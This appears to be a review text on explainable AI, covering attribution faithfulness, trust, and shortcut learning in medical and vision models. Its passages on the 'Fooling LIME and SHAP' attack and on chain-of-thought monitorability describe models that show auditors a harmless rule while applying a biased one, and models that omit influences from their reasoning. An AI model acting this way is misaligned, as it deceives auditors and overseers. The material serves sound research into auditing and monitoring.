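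A method that fails the randomisation test may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known where a good map should point. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. The result probably differs from the original one because a picture of a single bird gives a map little else to highlight, whether or not the model has been trained. The original tests are still used as a minimum check. A checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for users of attribution methods to report at least one of them, along with a faithfulness measure and any known failure modes that may apply.

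Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a firm that wants to deploy a biased model and expects a regulator to examine it with LIME or SHAP. Using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, they built a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone. Both tools work by altering real records, and many of the altered records look unlike any real one, so the researchers trained a second model to distinguish real records from altered ones. The combined system applied the racist rule to real records and applied a harmless rule, based on an invented feature, to altered ones.

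LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set, and in one example its coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero. SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of defendants. The version built to fool LIME still made the same decision as the racist rule for every defendant, and the version built to fool SHAP did so for 91%. The attack failed when the second model could not reliably recognise altered records.

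The weakness that these attacks exploit exists even without an attacker. An image with black patches lies outside the detector's operating conditions, so the detector's score on it may reveal little about how the detector handles real scenes. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses the underlying problem by requiring a faithful attribution's scores to predict the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance. It also requires that the model has been trained to handle the altered inputs those interventions create. This is practical for a new model, but an existing one would need more training.

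In recent experiments, attributions have matched the effects of interventions fairly weakly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of strengthening or suppressing those features. Features with larger scores tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores did not reliably predict whether a change would push the output up or down. An engineer could use such scores to decide which features to examine first, but not to establish what each one does.

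An attribution method can also have its own biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines text classifiers in a controlled setting where neither particular words nor their positions indicate the right class. If a method still favours certain words or positions there, the preference probably comes from the method, because the classifier had no reason to learn it.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

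Researchers have proposed many numerical measures of faithfulness. Two common ones measure how far the model's score falls when part of the input is removed. To test sufficiency, researchers keep only the part that the explanation picks out, and a small drop is good. To test comprehensiveness, they remove only that part, and a large drop is good.

Suppose an image shows two workers and a vehicle, and the detector gives a 90% probability that a person is present. Either worker alone would give 60%, a second worker adds nothing, and the vehicle adds 30 percentage points because vehicles usually appear with people. One explanation cites the first worker, and another cites the vehicle.

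| Explanation | Probability with only this part | Drop (sufficiency) | Probability without this part | Drop (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 60% | 30 points | 90% | 0 points |
| Vehicle | 30% | 60 points | 60% | 30 points |

The first worker is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, but the vehicle is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because the second worker makes up for the loss of the first. Both measures are correct about the detector. An engineer needs sufficiency to find out what would trigger an alarm and comprehensiveness to find out what the present score depends on.

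Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures and a third, called infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that the choice of measure partly determines which explanation ranks higher, so it is not neutral. In their view, the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, including what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons bear on that claim, and evaluators must justify those choices by the explanation's purpose and institutional setting. They are less pessimistic than some earlier researchers, whom they quote as doubting that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for some kinds of network.

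Infidelity is the average squared difference between the score changes an attribution predicts and the changes that occur. It differs between the two detectors even though their Shapley values are identical. For f, the values 20 and 10 predict that the score will drop by 20 when the figure is removed and by 10 when the jacket is removed, but the real drops are 30 and 20. Removing both lowers the score by 30, as predicted. If the three removals count equally, the infidelity is (100 + 100 + 0)/3, or about 67. For h, every prediction is exact and the infidelity is zero. An engineer given the infidelity score with the attribution would know to distrust the attribution for f.

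### Language models' written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. It reads like a rationale for the answer and requires no separate tool. But models learn to produce this text in training, as they learn to produce any other text, so a plausible chain of thought does not show how the model reached its answer.

There is a structural argument that some of a model's chain of thought must be part of its computation. Most language models are transformers, networks in which information passes through a fixed number of layers in order. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that information from a later layer can reach an earlier one only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. The argument doesn't cover problems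 that the model can solve within its layers, or guarantee that the words carry the same information for the model as for a reader.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They add a misleading hint to a question, identify the cases where the hint influenced the answer, and check whether the model's text acknowledges it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 such cases from 12 models with publicly available weights. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer shown to the user in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the remaining 32% or so, it acknowledged the hint in both.

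A user who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases. Many of these answers were at best justifications, since they left out a cause the researchers knew was there. The reasoning text was much better but still incomplete. These figures also cover only one planted cause, and a model that mentions the hint may leave out other influences.

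Models also skip steps without indicating this in their solutions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes solutions that contain plainly illogical shortcuts. The researchers tested whether models could recognise these errors by asking them, in a separate session, to judge their own solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a shortcut, which the researchers take as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. However, it also flagged 40 other solutions out of 69 in total, which weakens this evidence.

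A model's written reasoning can help reveal misbehaviour even when it is not a full account of the model's reasons, because a monitor needs only signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

This advantage may be shrinking. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control the form of their written reasoning. Better text prediction in the first stage of training improves unwritten reasoning, as do some changes to a model's structure. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase control over written reasoning, and so can training on text written by other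 models. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's own tests.

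Training may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and also in models without that problem. But text can be highly informative about an output without giving its cause. A well-argued justification for answer B lets a reader predict that the model will answer B, even if the model chose B because of a hint. The training therefore seems to reward behavioural accuracy more than explanation accuracy, although the text also became more relevant to the final answer.

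### Verifying the explanation method

An explanation method is itself software, so anyone who relies on it for assurance needs evidence that it works. ISO/IEC devotes one clause to evaluating the explainability component and another to how explainability helps evaluate the system.

Some of this evidence is easy to get. Shapley values have an exact definition, so testers can run a SHAP program on f = 10a + 20ab and check that it returns 20 and 10. On larger models, they can check that the values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. These tests verify that the program calculates Shapley values correctly. Validation is still needed to check whether Shapley values answer the engineer's question, since even a correct program would give f and h the same explanation.

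For a real neural network, testers usually have no correct explanation to check a proposed one against. Software engineers often face a similar problem when they don't know a program's correct output, and they use metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 20 degrees can still check that the program gives the same value for 160 degrees.

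*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies this idea to SHAP and LIME, using groups of different models that predict about equally well. On California housing data, both methods violated a faithfulness relation 6% of the time. On wine data with 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP violated it 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A stricter relation requires attributions to respond in proportion. On the housing data, SHAP violated it 51% of the time and LIME 33%, and on the wine data both violated it about 70% of the time. The attributions ranked features far better than random ones would have, so the methods carry information. But their error rates depend heavily on the data, so good results on one dataset do not transfer to another.

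Each of these checks depends on a definition of faithfulness, which needs justification, and on more software, which needs testing. A reviewer can stop this regress by reading an inherently interpretable model directly. Researchers can also stop it by planting a known cause, as they did with the hints and the two-object images, though success with planted causes may not carry over to unknown ones.

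An engineer can also treat the explanation as a prediction and test it. If LIME points to the orange jacket, the engineer can photograph the same worker in a dark coat and run the detector on that picture. If the alarm stays silent, the engineer has found a real fault, even if the LIME program is full of bugs. But if LIME points only to the worker's head and arms, there is no suspicious feature to test. Any extra confidence in the detector then depends on whether LIME would have revealed a dependence on jackets if there had been one.

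## Whether justified trust requires an explanation

Many people who call for explainable AI hold that nobody can justifiably trust a learned system without an explanation. This is a stronger claim than that explanations are useful, and it needs an argument like the following:

1. Trust in a system is justified only if there are good grounds to expect it to behave properly in its conditions of use.
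2. Tests of a learned system provide such grounds only for the conditions they sampled.
3. A faithful explanation provides them for other conditions too.
4. Nothing else does.

If all four claims are true, an explanation is necessary for justified trust in any learned system that will meet conditions its testers did not sample. Testing does have limits, as in the example of the wet runway at dusk, but controlled trials and proofs can also justify trust, so the claim that only an explanation can do so is false. An explanation is also seldom sufficient, because it seldom provides all the missing grounds for trust by itself. There is still a good case that explanations help, particularly when nobody can sample the conditions that matter or write down the requirement exactly.

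### Trust in results and trust in reasons

Almost everyone agrees that justified trust needs good grounds. They disagree about whether those grounds must include the system's reasons or only its results.

*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. Working properly can mean more than meeting the written requirements. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody wrote that down. Whether the belief would be justified depends on the person's evidence, so a new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works.

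How much people trust a system can differ from how much it deserves their trust. Kästner and colleagues describe a judge who trusts a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver who distrusts a navigation system despite knowing that it is reliable. An explanation can change one without the other. If the court system's supplier adds a fluent justification to each score, the judge may trust the system more, even though its scores are just as racist. If an engineer uses an explanation to find and fix a bug, the system deserves more trust, but users who never hear about the repair will not trust it more. An explanation may also fail to raise trust because the user already trusts the system completely, cannot follow the explanation, or learns from it that the system has a fault.

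*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted when it is caused by the system's trustworthiness. One way to check is to ask whether the user would trust a worse version of the system just as much. If so, the trust is not warranted. A judge who trusts a system for its fluent justifications fails this check, because the program that writes them could write equally fluent ones for a worse system.

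Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish trust that comes from a model's reasoning from trust that comes from its behaviour. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) quotes two conditions under which explanations could lead to trust: the user "successfully comprehends the true reasoning process of the model", and that process matches the user's idea of acceptable reasoning. Trust based on a model's reasoning requires an explanation by definition. The dispute is over whether a model's behaviour alone can justify trust. Bigdeli and colleagues think it can, because the use of a tool needs justifying, not the tool itself.

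Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI. For the kinds that are appropriate, Baron argues, good evidence from past performance is enough. Ning Fan replies that opacity disqualifies AI systems as objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

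Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives one reason to treat AI differently from people. When we trust a person, we may care about their ability, predictability, good will and integrity. A tool has no will or principles, so only its ability and predictability matter, and both concern behaviour. If a company runs the system, users also have to trust the company. Shen compares this to nuclear weapons: one country may trust that another's weapons work as advertised without trusting the country itself. An explanation of the model would reveal little about the company's motives.

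In science, trust between people may be harder to do without. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that scientists who depend on one another's work need to trust one another, not just rely on one another. Such trust requires agents who can be held accountable, and opaque AI creates a problem for it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs this trust but argues that people can take appropriate responsibility for what an opaque system produces. The disagreement is partly about who is responsible for a result. A laboratory that has tested its system thoroughly and accepts the blame for errors seems to address much of Koskinen's concern, even if nobody there can explain each output.

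### A sealed device with a perfect record

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) imagines an opaque military system that has been tested in a vast range of conditions and has always worked as intended. It argues that people could trust such a system, just as they trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. Shen gives the examples of doctors, who rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients, who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device.

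The patient has no explanation of how the pacemaker works, but the manufacturer's engineers do. They designed the circuit and can predict much of what would make it fail. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) makes a similar point about MRI scanners, whose workings people can explain in detail. These examples show that the user does not need an explanation, but they do not show that everyone can do without one.

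In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say why the process works. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing the output of an algorithm that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if the doctor can't explain how it works. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), citing work by Duede, concludes that if people establish reliability entirely from past performance, opacity makes no difference to whether the belief is justified.

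A perfect test record is only evidence of reliability. Suppose two sealed detectors have passed the same 3,000 tests, but one responds to people and the other responds to jackets. Reliabilism implies that, at an airport where some workers wear dark coats, users of the first detector are justified in trusting it and users of the second are not. But neither group can tell which detector it has. Kästner and colleagues use a different notion of justification, which requires that the person who holds a belief have access to the grounds for it. Assurance needs such grounds because it is confidence backed by evidence that an engineer can show to someone else.

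Durán and Jongsma require more than a good test score to count a system as reliable. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, explains that their signs of reliability include formal methods, expert competence and the practices of a research field. A system that scored people's criminality from photographs of their faces might pass a technical test, but it would not count as reliable, because expert knowledge suggests that facial structure does not indicate criminality. Their account therefore still involves reasons, since an expert who rejects the system is judging the information it uses, even if not how it combines that information. The same check would not distinguish between the two runway detectors, because both use photographs of the runway.

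People also can't tell from a good overall record which individual outputs to believe. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that other tools can deal with such problems without an explanation. For example, software can flag unusual cases, and researchers can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups. Buijsman replied in 2023 that a flag does not distinguish the unusual cases a model handles sensibly from those where it makes a gross mistake. Krishnan also suggested that knowing which features a model and a person each used is enough to weigh the model's output against the person's judgement. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they used different features. But if they used the same features and disagree, Buijsman pointed out, someone still has to find out whose reasoning was better. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help people catch mistakes.

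Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can do what their supporters promise. A user who relies on program P to explain algorithm A needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly, and if P is opaque too, the user has the same problem with P. Buijsman answers that explanation programs are often not opaque, and that heatmaps and other feature-importance methods correctly represent part of an algorithm's behaviour. The second claim is too strong, since some heatmaps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues erased what the network had learned. But an engineer can avoid an endless regress by testing an explanation's predictions, which doesn't require trusting the program that produced it.

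### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Buijsman examines a 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. These treatments are justified by experience and, ideally, by randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. London concludes that people should judge medical AI in the same way.

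London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was wrong. The surgeons had an explanation they could understand and act on, but they lacked good grounds for the operation.

Buijsman objects that treatments differ from decisions. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why a patient should take it, for instance because it has helped people with similar symptoms. Medical AI often makes or supports the decision itself, and people normally expect reasons for decisions. This objection is weaker than it looks because a doctor can also explain why they followed an opaque system by saying that it outperformed the alternatives in a trial. The doctor cannot give the system's reasons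 for this patient's diagnosis, but London disputes that those reasons are necessary.

A more serious reply is that a trial's result carries over to new patients only if whatever produced it stays the same. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that aspirin's mechanism is constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Freezing a model's weights removes this difference but does not protect the model from changes in the world. Véliz and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that has learned to use patients' postcodes. A toxic factory causes serious cancers in one area, so the algorithm rightly diagnoses a serious cancer when a scan from that area is unclear. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the same rule gives too many such diagnoses.

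Suppose the hospital examines 10,000 scans a year, including 100 unclear ones from that area. While the factory is open, 90 of those 100 patients have a serious cancer, so the rule is wrong 10 times. After the risk has gone, only 20 do, and the rule is wrong 80 times. The hospital's overall error rate rises by 0.7 percentage points. The errors are also hard to recognise, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have caused harm. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment.

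Aspirin acts on body chemistry that patients share, whereas the algorithm's rule worked only because of a temporary fact about one neighbourhood. To apply an old trial to new patients, doctors need evidence that the relevant conditions have stayed the same. They can gather some by repeating the trial in other places and years, and they do not strictly need to know the mechanism. But if an explanation had mentioned the postcode, the hospital would have known which condition to watch and could have acted when the factory closed.

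### A randomised trial in breast screening

Researchers can test a learned system much as they test a drug, by running a trial that measures what happens to patients. A more accurate system does not always produce better results for patients. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that the benefit also depends on how doctors and patients respond to the output. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues reply that a preference for accurate black boxes could be one too, if doctors ignore or misread their output. A trial of patient outcomes captures the effects of these human responses as well as the model's errors.

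*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports such a trial from Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI system marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists made the final decisions.

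Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, with no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

Finding more cancers is a benefit only if some of the extra ones would have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include cancers that screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that AI-supported screening would find more cancers in similar programmes, but weaker evidence that it would reduce interval cancers.

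The trial achieved these results without anyone needing an account of the network's reasoning, which is strong evidence against the claim that only an explanation can justify trust. The trial does not show that explanations are useless, since the marks showed radiologists where to look, and they could examine the marked area and reject the suggestion. Because the trial compared the whole AI-supported procedure with standard reading, it cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the risk scores.

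### A proof that a program can check

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof about matrix multiplication, an operation on square tables of numbers. It establishes that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables takes about n^2.25 arithmetic steps, and no fewer. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The paper includes a formalisation of the exponent in Lean, a proof checker.

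A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and the steps already accepted. It does not matter whether the model found the step by a sensible strategy or a lucky guess. In ISO/IEC's terms, the proof is a justification, because it is enough to establish the result, however the model came to write it. For the runway detector, a justification gave no evidence about how the system worked. Readers of a proof do not need such evidence, because they want to know whether the theorem is true, and the proof establishes that.

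The reader still has to trust that the checker is correct and that the formal statement defines the exponent as mathematicians do. Proving the wrong statement would be a failure of validation, which people guard against by reading the definitions. Reading them is far easier than explaining a large model, because the definitions are much shorter and people wrote them to be read.

The proof-checking case shows that something other than an explanation can provide good grounds for trust beyond sampled tests, but it does not help much with the runway detector. A proof checker needs an exact statement to check, and nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. An accepted proof also gives grounds for trusting only that theorem, not the model's next answer. If users see only proofs that the checker has accepted, they do not have to trust the model.

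### Running a model at will

Shen generalises the case against explanations, arguing that the ability to run a black box at will is both necessary and sufficient for evaluating trust. Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model. A person may be unaware that the model exists, know about it but have limited ability to run it, be able to run it on any input, or also be able to see and understand how it works.

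Shen then treats trust as a contract that specifies the tasks, the kind of data the model will receive and what counts as success. Anyone who can run the model on any task and data can measure whether it fulfils the contract, so they don't need to see inside it.

This follows only if the person also has the right data and can score the answers. A team that can run the runway detector on any image still may not know which images the detector will receive in service, or think to include a dark coat. Shen recognises this problem and says that testers can estimate the model's performance directly if they have plenty of samples from the conditions of use. Otherwise they have to infer it from whatever evidence they have, and Shen accepts that evidence about the model's inner workings can then be valuable. Such evidence may require little or no data, and it can show a reviewer that a model is unfair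 before anyone has settled on a definition of fairness.

Shen argues that running the model is necessary because theory and practice can differ, and quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Some programs also behave in ways that nobody can determine without running them. But Shen allows that knowing a model's inner workings can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. For example, a reviewer could approve the decision tree for the landing-gear alarm by comparing it with the eight rows of the truth table. Large models must in practice be run, but running them is sufficient only when the tests cover the conditions of use.

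### Readable models that give wrong answers

A fully readable model can still be a bad one. Even a perfect explanation of a model is not enough to work out its failure rate, because the rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose a runway detector uses radar measurements to sound an alarm for any moving object between 1.4 and 2.1 metres tall. A reviewer can understand this rule completely and see that it misses small children and anyone standing still. But to find out how often it would raise a false alarm, someone has to count the deer and maintenance carts that cross the runway.

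Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, classify systems by whether they are explainable and whether they are valid. They define validation as ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, which is mostly a matter of testing. They consider explainable systems that haven't been fully validated useful for exploration but unsuitable for high-stakes work, whereas a validated medical tool can give trustworthy results without being explainable. They want regulators to make validation central, but warn that this must not become an excuse for opacity where explanations are practical and useful. They leave open how far systems that keep changing can be validated.

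*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. A heatmap may show which part of a chest X-ray influenced a model's output, but the doctor still has to guess which feature of that part was responsible. The paper recommends validating models thoroughly instead of relying on current methods for explaining individual decisions.

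Cynthia Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for trust, but concludes that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Shen quotes her claim that post-hoc "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. An interpretable model removes any doubt about whether the explanation is faithful, and testers can still run it on as many cases as they like. When it is as accurate as a black box, it therefore offers the same test evidence along with a faithful explanation. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Shen replies that for many important tasks, transparent models have not matched the best black boxes. When an interpretable model is less accurate, the choice depends on whether the benefits of being able to read it outweigh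 its extra errors.

Scott Robbins raised another objection in 2019. He argued that to use an explanation, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable, and programmers could then write those considerations into ordinary software instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write a complete set of rules. A driving examiner can tell whether a learner braked for a good reason but could not write a program that drives. Similarly, an engineer who cannot define a person in pixels still knows that a system should not identify people by looking for jackets.

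Explanations can thus provide evidence without being conclusive. Suppose 200 of 1,000 detectors depend on jackets, and an explanation method highlights the jacket for 70% of those detectors and, wrongly, for 10% of the others. It will highlight the jacket for 140 of the 200 and 80 of the remaining 800. An engineer who sees the jacket highlighted should therefore put the chance of a real dependence at 140 out of 220, or about 64%. If the jacket is not highlighted, the chance falls from 20% to 60 out of 780, or about 8%.

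The reduction to 8% helps, but it is far from enough to justify trusting the detector on a runway. Explaining more images with the same method may not lower the figure much further, because the method could miss the dependence each time for the same reason. A highlighted jacket is more useful because it gives the engineer a specific fault to test for, even though more than a third of these warnings are false.

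## Faults that explanations can find and tests can miss

The runway detector that responds to jackets gives the right answer for the wrong reason whenever the person on the runway is wearing one. The main engineering argument for explanations is that they expose such faults, which ordinary tests can miss. The evidence partly supports this. Explanations have revealed dangerous faults in systems with high test scores, but so has testing in new places, and common explanation methods often miss faults that nobody already suspects.

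The jacket detector relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data but that the designers did not mean the system to use. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces.

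### Why a held-out test rewards a shortcut

Developers usually collect one set of labelled examples, train the model on most of them and hold back the rest for testing. The held-out examples show whether the model has merely memorised its training data. But a shortcut that works on the training examples works just as well on the held-out ones, because both come from the same source.

A faulty model can even score higher on a test than a sound one. Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 images of people, 980 of them in bright jackets. One detector responds to the jackets and detects 980 people. Another responds to human figures, misses some that are small or partly hidden, and detects 960. A team that chooses by test score will pick the jacket detector. At an airport where only 600 of every 1,000 people wear bright jackets, the jacket detector will detect 600, while the figure detector will still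 detect about 960.

In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) likewise says that medical models achieve high accuracy on the test set by learning such patterns.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the best-known examples, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.

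The researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit, they could have sent home the patients who most needed that treatment.

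The researchers chose logistic regression over the more accurate networks. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. They knew how to fix this in a network too, for instance by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network could have learned to recommend sending them home.

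Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a newer kind of readable model. It calculates a risk score as a sum:

score = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ depends on a single feature, such as age, so a doctor can view it as a graph. Each fᵢⱼ depends on two features, so a doctor can view it as a heatmap. The model had 46 single features and ten pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods, so the readable model was no less accurate on these data.

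The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. Another graph showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the network from the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew this at the time because the rule-based system had not produced rules about these conditions. The researchers had been right to worry about further problems. The evidence about the network is indirect, however, because nobody had looked inside it. A readable model can reveal a misleading pattern that other models trained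 on the same data are likely to have learned, but it doesn't prove that they have.

Testing at another hospital might not have revealed the asthma fault. If that hospital also sends patients with asthma to intensive care, the model will predict their survival correctly there too. The records show what happened to patients after treatment, but the admission decision depends on what would happen without it. An experiment that withheld treatment from some patients could measure this, but would usually be unethical. The model therefore passes verification against a requirement to predict deaths in hospital records, but fails validation for deciding whom to admit. Caruana notes in his slides that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

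Readers can spot the fault in the graph only if they know that asthma is dangerous. A harmful pattern with no obvious medical meaning could pass the same review. Even if engineers remove the asthma feature and retrain the model, it could learn part of the same pattern from a related feature, such as wheezing.

### Horses and a source tag

A post-hoc explanation can also reveal a shortcut in a model whose workings people can't interpret. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a deep neural network with an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both scored very well on a standard set of 9,963 photographs, including on the photographs of horses.

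The researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output score and gives each pixel a share of it. For the deep network, the resulting heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. For the older classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and pictures of other things generally did not. Nobody had noticed the tags because people seldom look through thousands of images one by one.

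Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested what the heatmap suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the deep network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edited pictures are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, but the researchers might never have thought to make them without it.

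The deep network had also learned a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the edges of other pictures. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only with a program that grouped similar heatmaps from the whole dataset. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

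The same program found four strategies that the older classifier used for horses. One detected a horse and rider, one detected hurdles and other riding equipment, and two detected source tags, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. An overall accuracy score combines the results of all four strategies.

In another example, a network reached superhuman scores at a pinball video game. The heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers, and the researchers found that it nudged the virtual table so that the ball repeatedly crossed a scoring switch. On a real machine, this would probably end the game. The explanation was less essential here because anyone watching the network play could have seen the trick.

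### A fault found by testing at another hospital

Testing a model on data from a new source can also reveal shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

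The likely cause was the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. More than nine in ten of the positive images therefore came from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the negative ones came from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The researchers also trained a network to identify which of the two hospitals an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

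To isolate the cause, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

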